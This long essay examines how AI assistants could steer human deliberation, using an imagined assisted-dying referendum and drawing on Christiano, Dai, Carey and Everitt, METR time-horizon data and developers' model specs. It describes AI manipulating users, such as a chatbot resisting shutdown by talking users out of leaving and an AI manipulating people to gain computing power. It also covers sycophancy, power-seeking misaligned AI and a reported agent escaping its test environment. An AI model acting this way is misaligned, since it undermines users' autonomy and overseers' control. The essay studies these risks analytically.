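| Every state of mind she could reach, each of which must prefer having the AI to not having it | Sometimes only doing nothing qualifies |

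Training a model on people's ratings of its replies resembles giving it the goal of pleasing the user at the end, and Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain sycophancy.

Christiano's act-based agent is closest to an AI that considers only the next step. A short horizon prevents long campaigns of persuasion because the AI never plans that far ahead. But clickbait works in a single step, and the resulting loss of trust comes too late for a short-sighted system to take it into account. Christiano's fix was to use the preferences the user would have on reflection, which moves his design towards satisfying one privileged set of preferences. A person or an AI then has to estimate what those preferences are.

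The last goal in the table is the most cautious. Suppose the voter could come to support or oppose the bill. Both versions of her might accept instructions for voting by post. An argument that moved her from no to yes would not meet the goal if the version who opposes the bill counted her yes vote as a loss. A rule like this protects her from manipulation, but it could also rule out most of what makes deliberation worthwhile.

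Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh a friend's present wishes against her future ones.

### Control over the off-switch

A user might accept some influence as long as she could always stop it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) work out what this requires. Their example is a chatbot whose developer trained it to keep people talking. The chatbot might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new chat window after she closes the old one.

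Carey and Everitt set three conditions. The AI must be obedient, meaning it always shuts down properly when the user asks. It must keep the user vigilant, so that she asks it to stop whenever she can expect continuing to be worse than stopping. It must also be cautious, so that she can expect no harm from shutting it down. Without caution, an AI could make itself indispensable and leave her no sensible way to stop it.

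They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions does its user no harm on average. The vigilant user asks the AI to stop whenever going on would be worse than stopping, and the obedient AI stops, so whenever she lets it continue, going on is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well, on average, as if she had shut it down every time, and caution ensures that shutting it down would have been harmless.

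The guarantee covers only the decision to shut down. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the AI could still influence the user's mood, her preferences or her instructions about other things, as long as it did enough good to make up for this. They imagine an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Likewise, the voter's assistant could sway her vote a little and still be well worth keeping on because it saved her weeks of reading.

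Their work also shows a drawback of an obvious remedy, giving the AI no stake in what the user decides. An earlier method called causal indifference removes an AI's incentive to influence the instruction it receives, but gives it no incentive to keep the user properly informed. An assistant with nothing to gain from either vote might have no reason to correct a voter's mistakes.

### Wei Dai's two problems

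Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks that even an AI with good intentions could corrupt people's values. Machine-learning systems often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Engineers can also construct adversarial examples, such as a photograph altered slightly so that a system mislabels it. Dai sees no reason to think human values lack similar weaknesses. They may work sensibly only in a narrow range of familiar situations.

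An AI trying to help could take people outside that range in several ways. It could give them power faster than their moral thinking develops, or offer them pleasures they can't resist. In trying to find out what they like most, it could in effect search for adversarial examples. It could also sincerely offer moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

The voter might ask her assistant to put into words what she feels about her father's death. If it writes a thousand versions and shows her the one it predicts she will find most convincing, it is doing what she asked. But the search selects for whatever convinces her, whether through insight or by exploiting a weakness in her judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of search to make a small model more persuasive, although persuasion was their aim.

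One reader asked Dai how values could be wrong, since people judge everything else by them. Dai said he was unsure how to put the idea formally, but that people's reactions to very unfamiliar situations may be close to random, and it doesn't seem right to treat a random reaction as somebody's real values.

Dai's other problem is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve someone else. He thinks the attacker has the advantage, because a campaign can easily measure whether its target has accepted a view and an AI can learn to produce that result, but nobody knows how to train a defender to tell manipulation from useful discussion. The voter could block every outside message, but then she would learn nothing from them. People who are unsure of their values are most vulnerable because they need to stay open to argument, while people who are certain can tell their AI to filter out anything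 that might change their minds.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was more hopeful. He argued that people can reason explicitly, notice when they are out of their depth, and distrust their first reactions. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that reasoning and instinct can check each other, but said both can fail in the same direction. Human persuaders alone drew people into cults and Nazism despite both, and he doubts the check would hold against a much stronger persuader.

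Shah also suggested that an AI could warn its user about a one-sided letter, or tell her that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite and ask if she still wanted to read this one. Dai replied that such a warning would nearly always be true. If her own AI's counterarguments could mislead her too, reading them would not protect her. Shah guessed, with numbers he called "very fake," that AI persuasion was about a hundred times less likely than misaligned AI to pose an existential risk. Dai put the ratio between one and five.

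Christiano conceded most of the argument. He agreed that people judge badly in some situations and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone. He disagreed about priorities because he thought his own effort would do more good on intent alignment. He also noted that developers can train the people who supervise an AI during development, but can't substitute them for its users. In a referendum, the users are the whole electorate, and no government can restrict the vote to people trained to resist persuasion.

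Dai argues from an analogy, and no experiment has measured how much moral judgment deteriorates in the conditions he describes. His argument still shows that an assistant's good intentions are not enough to make its influence acceptable.

### Why reflection may have no single endpoint

If we knew what the voter would conclude after perfect reflection, we could define steering as anything that took her away from that conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once leaned towards the view that a person's true values are those an idealized version of her would hold, but he now doubts that this version is well defined.

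His argument starts with a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written into a slot in its program. Engineers could give this robot more knowledge and intelligence without changing what is in the slot. People have no such slot, and their values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and feelings, so idealizing people partly creates the values it is supposed to reveal.

Somebody therefore has to choose the process. Even full information may not be a neutral choice, because a being that knew everything would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why. He can't tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. The order in which a person learns things might also matter, as it does in the toy model. Two versions of the same person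 could read the same books in different orders and end up with different values.

She could choose the process by her present standards, but these may conflict, or she may be mistaken about them. If she instead asks which process her idealized self would choose, her reasoning is circular. Almost any process that changes people's values, including brainwashing, can leave them grateful for the change. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who would have called this effect corruption before reading the novel would call it insight afterwards.

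Carlsmith offers replies to his own argument. Most reasonable processes may converge. Even if they don't, they may still agree on a lot, since none of his plausible idealized selves wants to torture cats. A vague standard can rule out terrible conclusions without settling close questions. He ends up treating the idealized selves as possible advisors, and thinks a person must still choose which of them to listen to.

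This supports Christiano's proposal in one respect. If the voter's ideal conclusion does not yet exist, a sovereign AI could not simply calculate it, and she has a reason to decide for herself. But then nobody can measure steering as a distance from the right answer.

Another reader of Dai's essays distrusted reflection altogether. This reader argued that a man with a grand theory of society may reason his way into believing that a whole class of people must die, and that only his gut feeling that killing is wrong will stop him.

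Dai answered that instincts are also unreliable outside the conditions that formed them. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. A player can't tell by instinct whether he may switch it off, and leaving it running is not obviously the safe choice. Dai accepts that reflection often goes wrong, and wants people to check reasoning and instinct against each other. An assistant can support this by treating a user's unease as evidence. If the voter accepts every step of an argument and still recoils from its conclusion, the assistant should help her look for the faulty step, while allowing that her reaction may be what needs to change.

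### Standards for acceptable influence

If some influence is unavoidable and there is no perfect conclusion to aim for, an assistant's designers need another way to judge its influence. They could ask whether the user would approve if she learned how the assistant had affected her. This test catches secret sponsorship, flattery, and any trick that works only while she is unaware of it. But approval is easy to get afterward. In the toy model, two of the arguments now seem far-fetched to the voter who ended at 0.75, so she may be glad the assistant left them until last. It is better to ask her beforehand, while she is still at 0.5, and to tell her that another order would take her to 0.25.

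Influence might also be acceptable if it works through reasons. This standard rules out an assistant that wears her down, hurries her, or exploits her grief. It doesn't limit how the assistant selects or orders arguments, because every argument in the toy model is a reason. Carlsmith discusses a related test, which is to suspect any method that could have persuaded someone of anything. But he notes that people come to love their hometowns in much the same way wherever they grow up, and nobody thinks this love is illegitimate. The test also misses harmful ideas that persuade because of their content.

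A different standard requires that an assistant's influence serve neither the assistant's own aims nor those of the company behind it. This correctly rules out a campaign's chatbot. But it would not rule out the AI that moved money away from the Global Fund for Women in the charity experiment, which apparently had no such aim, or an assistant of the kind Dai fears, which would have none either. Aims are also hard to observe. Carey and Everitt defined control by an AI's behavior partly because testers can check behavior without seeing inside the system.

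The most measurable standard is that independent assistants should lead similar people to similar conclusions. It can be applied without knowing the right answer. Researchers could assign voters at random to different assistants, or to the same assistant with the arguments in a different order, and compare how they would vote. A gap as large as that between 0.75 and 0.25 would show that the choice of assistant was determining their votes. But if all the assistants shared a slant, this test would not detect it. And if Carlsmith is right that honest reflection can lead to different conclusions, some gap would remain even between excellent assistants.

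No single standard is sufficient, but each fails in a different way. An assistant would still influence people if it told them about the alternatives in advance, relied on reasons, had no stake in the result, and produced much the same votes as its rivals, but its influence would be much less likely to decide the referendum.

### What the remedies catch and miss

Consulting several assistants exposes invented facts and the peculiarities of a single product, but it is less useful against weaknesses the products share. Altered images that fool one image classifier often fool others, and chatbots trained on similar text and similar human ratings could also share faults.

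Consulting assistants one after another can also reinforce the view a person formed with the first. Suppose the voter in the toy model reaches 0.75 with one assistant, then asks another that presents the opposing arguments first. She ignores those, hears the favorable ones again, and ends at about 0.81. A citizens' assembly could avoid this by giving different assistants to different tables and comparing the tables' conclusions before they talk to each other. But with only a hundred or so members, it would detect only large differences.

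In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Debate should catch false claims and convenient omissions, because the opponent has a reason to point them out. It will miss an error that neither side wants to raise, and it may reward the better speaker. Alternating speeches would also leave the toy voter at 0.45 or 0.55, depending on which side spoke first. Researchers can test whether debate leads judges to the truth when a question has a known answer, but the question of whether the bill is right has none.

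Disclosure is easy and deals with hidden sponsors, but it does little about influence that people can't feel. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, the chatbot's advice influenced participants even when they knew it came from a chatbot. A general warning that an assistant may be biased can also make people reject good corrections. A specific disclosure seems more useful, such as telling the voter that most people reach the opposite conclusion when they hear the other side's arguments first.

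Testers can also look for political bias by asking for a speech in favor of the bill, then using the same wording to ask for one against it. They compare the length, evidence, caveats and refusals. This catches an assistant that writes three confident pages for one side and one hedged paragraph for the other. But an assistant that flattered everyone would pass, because it would agree with supporters and opponents equally. The test also reveals little about how an assistant answers open questions such as "What should I know about this bill?", which have no opposing version. And equal treatment is the wrong goal where the evidence favors one side. If doctors predict the time of death poorly, the assistant should say so to both sides.

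### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two of the largest developers have published documents on how their models should treat users' decisions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) announced a new version of the Model Spec built around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

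Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that addresses the difficulty in Christiano's design. A model that only follows literal instructions or seeks immediate approval is of little use in cases its users did not foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, and raise such points with her when appropriate. It must not treat its forecast of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

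The voter's assistant may therefore tell her that she might regret a vote cast in anger, but it may not act as if she had already changed her mind. This keeps the decision with her, but it doesn't settle which considerations the assistant should raise or in what order, and most of the steering in the toy model comes from those choices. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

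Earlier versions dealt with manipulation more directly. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it would not allow people to use its models to manipulate others, undermine human autonomy, or erode civic participation. Mowshowitz reports that these red lines have not changed. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an older version, OpenAI asked models to avoid "steering users with an agenda." That wording does not cover a chatbot that steers its users by accident.

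Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It adds a version of the approval standard: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself.

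Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because judgment can adapt to new situations, but it admits that this makes Claude less predictable and harder to evaluate. This is a drawback for deliberation, because outsiders can easily check whether a model follows a rule such as "always give the strongest argument on each side," but they would need many conversations to find out whether its judgment leans one way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* puts more weight on explicit rules, partly because they give people something concrete to examine and question.

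A developer's interests are another source of influence. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, welcomes the constitution but says it avoids addressing a possible conflict between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to a trustworthy flow of information. He asks how that loyalty would affect Claude's answers to researchers who criticize the company, or to users comparing Claude with its competitors. Anthropic has no obvious stake in assisted dying, but it would have a large one in a referendum on regulating AI companies.

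Evidence on whether the models comply is limited. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. In NPR's test, most of the chatbots stopped refusing to suggest candidates when users pressed them. Anthropic's large study of Claude covers conversations from December 2025, a month before the constitution came out, so it can't show whether the constitution had any effect. The study could serve as a baseline if Anthropic graded a later sample the same way.

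## Keeping deliberation apart from competition and in step with AI

Even if the voter's assistant followed all of its developer's rules, two campaigns would still be competing for her vote, and AI would keep improving while she decided. In 2021, Christiano addressed the first of these pressures by proposing to decouple deliberation from competition, that is, to keep campaigns, wars and other contests for power from determining what people conclude.

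### Alice and Bob

In Christiano's example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, disagree about what to do with the future. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. But they would have to halt economic development as well as war, because a factory that Bob builds today could give him an advantage later. Christiano doesn't dismiss this idea, but he thinks it is too uncertain to rely on.

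They could instead compete now and deliberate afterwards, the way people put off thinking about what matters until they retire. But years of competition change people, so by the time Alice deliberates, she may have values she picked up while trying to win.

With aligned AI, people could deliberate and compete at the same time. Each would hand the competition over to an AI system that keeps its user safe, fends off attacks and gathers flexible influence, meaning resources such as money, land and computing power that are useful for almost any goal. Alice could spend years reading and arguing with her friends before deciding whether she wants to build cities or protect forests, and then tell the AI how to use what it had gathered. She would lose nothing by staying out of the competition, because her own efforts would add so little to the AI's.

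None of this works if the AI is misaligned. Alice's best way to keep up with Bob might then be to use an AI that seeks power for itself, and she would eventually be competing with that AI too.

Christiano imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation. When a reader pressed him, he conceded that this might not be realistic. His tentative best guess was that people would quickly agree on protections for anyone who deliberated slowly, and that some would then take years or decades.

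A citizens' assembly tries to keep deliberation apart from competition on a small scale. Nobody wins a seat by campaigning, and the organizers can pay members for their time and keep lobbyists out of the room, protections that voters at home don't have.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Alice can think slowly without losing out to Bob only if her AI gains influence about as fast as his. Christiano calls the general version of this condition the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds if, for any strategy an AI with other goals could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with aligned AI could use a similar one and gain similar influence.

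The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the player who goes second had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if she were going second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

Christiano's version is looser, and a lot depends on whether it holds. Suppose Alice starts with 60 percent of the wealth and Bob with 40. If her AI can copy every investment his AI makes, both fortunes grow at the same rate and she still has 60 percent when she finishes thinking. But if his fortune grows by 10 percent a year and hers by 7, he overtakes her in the fifteenth year and has about 60 percent after thirty years.

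Alice's fortune might grow more slowly than Bob's because her goals are harder to check. If Bob wants as many factories as possible, his AI can count them, whereas nobody can easily measure progress towards a good society. Simple goals also make it easier to build institutions and coalitions. And Alice has to stay alive and sane to finish deliberating, so her AI must spend resources on protecting her. Carlsmith similarly worries that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering could lose to "locust-like" values that prize growth for its own sake, even if people had solved alignment.

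The assumption can also fail when both sides can lose. A critic showed this with a game between two equally strong players, whom we can call Alice and Bob. Each values winning at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. Alice values a victory for Bob at 2, but he values hers at 0. Alice moves first and can surrender, pass or attack. An attack has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining them both. If she passes, Bob gets the same three options. If he also passes, each has an even chance of winning.

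Bob would attack, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him and passing only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Alice can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her. Attacking is worth 1.8 and surrendering 2, so she surrenders. Bob wins without a fight, although he is no stronger than Alice, because she has more to lose from fighting.

Dai also saw a problem with corrigibility itself. An AI that defers to Alice will respect her mistakes, and it can't copy a brilliant strategy if she has to understand it first. Christiano replied that she only needs to want her AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want." Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier written about much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes to argue that the AI was safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano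 answered that the narrow designs were steps in training, not the AI that people would eventually use. The disagreement was not settled, and Dai still wanted a detailed account of how one AI could be both deferential and fully competitive.

### Persuasion between rivals

Christiano concedes that he can't fully separate deliberation from competition, mainly because of persuasion. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't and they have differences to settle. But when they talk, Bob can leave out inconvenient facts, mislead Alice or play on her fears. Once each suspects the other of doing this, both have a reason to become smarter faster, even if that means trusting an AI they haven't properly checked.

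Many conversations in the referendum mix deliberation with competition. When an opponent of the bill tells the voter about a patient who felt pushed into dying, he is both helping her deliberate and trying to win.

Christiano thinks intent alignment doesn't solve this, and he doubts that anything solves it cleanly. Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other. Either might also turn hostile, which would make it hard to come back together. They could instead agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. They would need to agree early, and to define manipulation well enough to enforce the agreement, which Dai said almost nobody was working on.

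One reader feared that persuasion would become so powerful that only small groups who already trusted one another could deliberate, and that they couldn't pass on what they had learned to anyone else. Another noted that Bob could target Alice's intentions. If he can change what she wants, her loyal AI will use her resources for his ends without his having to defeat it.

Limits on persuasion would also leave some groups worse off. A ban on political advertising during the referendum would hurt the richer campaign, which would have a strong incentive to oppose the ban or to spend its money before the ban took effect.

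### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Christiano finds decoupling a little frightening because competition now has some useful effects. Suppose Alice never gets around to thinking about what her resources are for, Bob's community reasons so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and their neighbor Charlie is so careless that he will eventually build a dangerous AI. At present, all three would tend to lose ground to people who think more clearly. Under perfect decoupling, they would keep everything they have, and the rest of the world could only wait for them to change.

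He suggests keeping some safe kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. A careful person could also test herself by looking for choices that would make her lose in open competition and asking whether she still stands by them.

Dai took the worry much further, asking whether deliberation has progressed this far only because of competition. European Enlightenment norms of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their rivals' living standards. He thinks that without that pressure, norms could drift as clothing fashions do, because people hold beliefs partly to signal who they are. He also gave the example of several people close to him who had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen using hacked voting machines. One of them, whom he had trusted with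 much of his money, feared for his life because he was about to have a COVID vaccine.

Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding is widespread and permanent. Dai thought people's failure to deliberate well would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, would destroy 10 percent and "hard" ones another 10 percent. Competition might halve the easy losses, which by his estimate would save about 5 of the 20 percentage points.

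These figures are guesses that nobody can check, but Christiano estimated that bad deliberation would do about as much harm as misaligned AI, and that work on improving deliberation received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment. His optimism depends on the answer to Dai's question about what makes people snap out of bad ideas.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Alice and Bob would do well to make a deal early, while neither knows who will end up more powerful, because both then have a reason to promise that the winner will treat the loser with respect. But they are talking slowly while their AI systems compete quickly. By the time they are ready to agree, one may be far ahead and have no reason to promise anything.

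Christiano has no real solution to this problem, though it worries him less than persuasion does. Alice and Bob could quickly make a minimal agreement, such as promising to avoid news of the contest until they have a better one. They could also agree to divide resources long afterwards according to an accurate prediction of the bargain they would have struck without knowing how the contest would turn out. His strangest suggestion is that a victorious Alice could simulate a world in which Bob had won. If Bob might have done the same, Alice could be in his simulation, which gives her a reason to be generous.

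A referendum allows a simpler version. Before the first opinion polls, neither campaign knows which side will need protection, so that is the best time to agree that doctors may refuse to take part if yes wins and that the government will pay for better palliative care if no wins. It is also the best time to agree on when the loser may ask for another vote.

### How much AI changes during a year of deliberation

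All of this takes time, and AI is improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the improvement with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks.

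Suppose the country takes twelve months to get from the assembly's first meeting to polling day. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 3.3 times in that period, a roughly tenfold increase. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, so a model released around polling day could complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

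Real decisions often take longer than a year. France's citizens' convention on the end of life met from December 2022 to April 2023, but it was only advising on a future law. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly began to discuss abortion in November 2016, and the country voted in May 2018. New Zealand held a binding referendum on assisted dying in October 2020, more than three years after the bill entered parliament in June 2017. Here is how far time horizons would grow over periods of those lengths at the current rate:

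| Process | Approximate length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A snap campaign | 3 weeks | 1.1 times |
| French convention | 4 months | 2 times |
| Imagined assembly and referendum | 12 months | 10 times |
| Irish assembly to referendum | 18 months | 32 times |
| New Zealand bill to referendum | 40 months | 2,200 times |

The bottom row isn't a forecast, since the trend has already changed once and might change again. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to about 3.3 times a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October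 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge the estimate for themselves.

The current growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent regardless of how the analysis treated uncertainty about human completion times. This implies that time horizons grow by a factor of about 8 to 13 a year. The horizon estimates are less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

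A tenfold rise in a model's time horizon doesn't mean that the model is ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The tasks also leave out most of what an assembly does. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) explained that the tasks were self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person, which is almost all of the work for an assistant that helps a hundred people argue about assisted dying.

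Given the tenfold figure, any assessment of the assistants from the assembly's first meeting will probably be badly out of date by the last, though the figure doesn't measure how much more persuasive or helpful they will become. The organizers could keep the same model throughout, which would at least let members get to know its faults. But the campaigns would keep upgrading theirs, and by the final weeks they would be using much stronger models against people whose assistants were a year old.

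### Technology that outruns philosophy

METR's measure covers software because software is easy to check. Dai has worried for years about a related problem, that AI will speed up technology more than it speeds up philosophy, so people will gain new powers faster than they learn what to do with them.

Dai borrows an idea from the theory of computation. Some problems, such as a sudoku, may be hard to solve, but anyone can quickly check a proposed answer. A plan that has to succeed whatever an opponent does is harder to check, because the checker must consider every reply. Computer scientists arrange such problems in levels called the polynomial hierarchy, each of which adds another "for every" or "there is" to the problem. Dai suspects that several approaches to alignment will produce AI that is best at intellectual problems resembling those on the lower levels. Philosophy may lie high up in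 the hierarchy or outside it, since a good moral argument has to survive objections that nobody has thought of yet.

Alignment alone would not prevent the harm. Dai imagines a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an aligned AI that is superb at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Nobody wants the weapons to exist, but if several countries have the AI, each has a reason to ask for them, and its AI would try to provide them. One reader suggested that a helpful AI would learn the missing skills. Dai thought it might also help to first build an AI that is good at making agreements, although he wondered whether a corrigible AI would have to let its user break them.

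A little evidence now supports him. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that models designed useful. Developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which is much easier to do for code than for ethics.

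But two tasks can't establish a general law, and scoring other people's arguments is only a small part of philosophy. The models could also catch up. For the referendum, the gap would matter most if, during the year, AI gave doctors new ways to prolong life or predict death while the assembly had no better help than before in deciding what those changes meant.

### Slowing AI down

If people can't keep up with AI, the developers could slow down. In September, Amodei (2026), who is now Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." In November he followed it with an outline for legislation that includes a speed limit, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it to help build the next.

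Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with their best existing AI model, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, and four months would be a third of the time the assembly needs. The estimate depends on the forecasting model, but the reasoning behind it is sound. The wait also restricts how a company uses its new model in research, so it would not by itself keep that model away from the campaigns.

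Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which delays superintelligence by 37 days in the same forecast. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the company is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the 50 to 85, which he considered fairer.

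In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same difficulty led Christiano to prefer decoupling to a pause. Delay also harms people who need new treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and some patients who would ask for an assisted death might live if research moved faster.

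In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the AI race is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A rule that slows everyone equally would tend to preserve the leader's position.

### Limits relative to people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It addresses the speed of AI development only indirectly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

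In principle, this comes closer to what the assembly needs than a waiting period does, because it ties the permitted level of AI to what people can handle. The weak point is the measure OpenAI suggests, perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. The company regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but it doesn't show whether a retired bus driver on the assembly can follow the model's argument about palliative sedation, or tell when the model is leading her.

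OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It has not said where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a first draft. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that this put it at a real disadvantage. The episode is also a good argument for shared rules, since a developer that pauses alone falls behind those that don't.

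### A long reflection

A more ambitious idea is to let technology advance but postpone irreversible choices until people have thought about them for a very long time. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call this a long reflection. Christiano imagines that many people alive today would keep living recognizable lives, free of hunger and disease, while AI systems did incomprehensible things elsewhere. People would change themselves only gradually, because the moral changes he trusts have come from many people thinking and talking, adjusting their norms and raising new generations.

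Delaying the largest choices could lose very little. Christiano estimated that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the value at stake, so a century would lose about one ten-millionth. If a century of thought raised the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, the gain would be about 100,000 times the loss.

The calculation assumes that everyone waits. If one group sends out spaceships early, it may claim the nearest stars, and its ships may travel too far for those aboard to join any later discussion. Christiano expects strong global coordination before then, but he is less sure that the resulting pause would be long enough for people to deliberate at human speed. A long reflection also leaves plenty of time for the drift in norms that Dai describes.

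It doesn't help the voter at all, because patients will die under one law or the other while she reflects, and keeping the present law is also a decision.

### Deliberating faster with AI

The assembly could instead use AI to shorten its own work. An assistant can read a thousand medical papers overnight, and systems like the Habermas Machine can turn many opinions into a draft within minutes. The time saved depends on how much of the assembly's work is of this kind. Suppose it spends six of its twelve months on reading and drafting, and the other six on members listening to each other and thinking things over. If AI makes the reading and drafting ten times faster, the total falls to 0.6 + 6 = 6.6 months. Time horizons would still grow about 3.6 times in that period. Even if AI did its half instantly, the assembly would need six months.

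Organizers could cut the other half only by removing what makes the conclusions the members' own. A member who hears a nurse's evidence in March and changes her mind in May may have needed the two months. A faster schedule also gives everyone less chance to notice an error in a summary or a slant in how the assistants present the arguments, so organizers would do better to use the time saved for checking than to hold the vote earlier.

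### Decisions that expire

A country can also decide now and commit to deciding again later. The assisted dying law could lapse after three years unless voters or parliament renewed it, and a vote against the law could come with a guarantee of another referendum. People could then correct a mistaken decision, including one that an AI assistant had steered them into.

Christiano likes such arrangements partly because he thinks the main danger in the "easy" failures of deliberation is that people will permanently lock in a poor view. AI could make this easier by enforcing commitments that no later generation can undo. He counts this risk among his largest concerns about AI after alignment, and he would consider restricting some kinds of binding commitment even when people want to make them.

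An expiry date can end a rule but can't reverse its effects. Nobody can bring back a person who died under the law, or compensate one who died in pain because the law failed. Repeated votes are also expensive and keep the campaigns running permanently. A fixed date may suit AI badly, since three years is ten doublings at the current rate, or roughly a thousandfold rise in time horizon. Legislators could require an earlier review after certain events, such as a large change in how well doctors can predict death, or evidence that a popular assistant had been favoring one side.

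Canada has tried something similar. When its parliament widened access to assisted dying in 2021, it excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness, and set the exclusion to end after two years. The deadline made parliament return to the question in 2023 and 2024, but both times it chose to wait and extended the exclusion, the second time to March 2027.

A lot therefore depends on whether the law lapses or continues if nobody acts, because the side favored by the default only has to block a vote. The two campaigns would find it much easier to agree on the default before the referendum, while each still thinks it might lose.

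## The institutions the proposal needs

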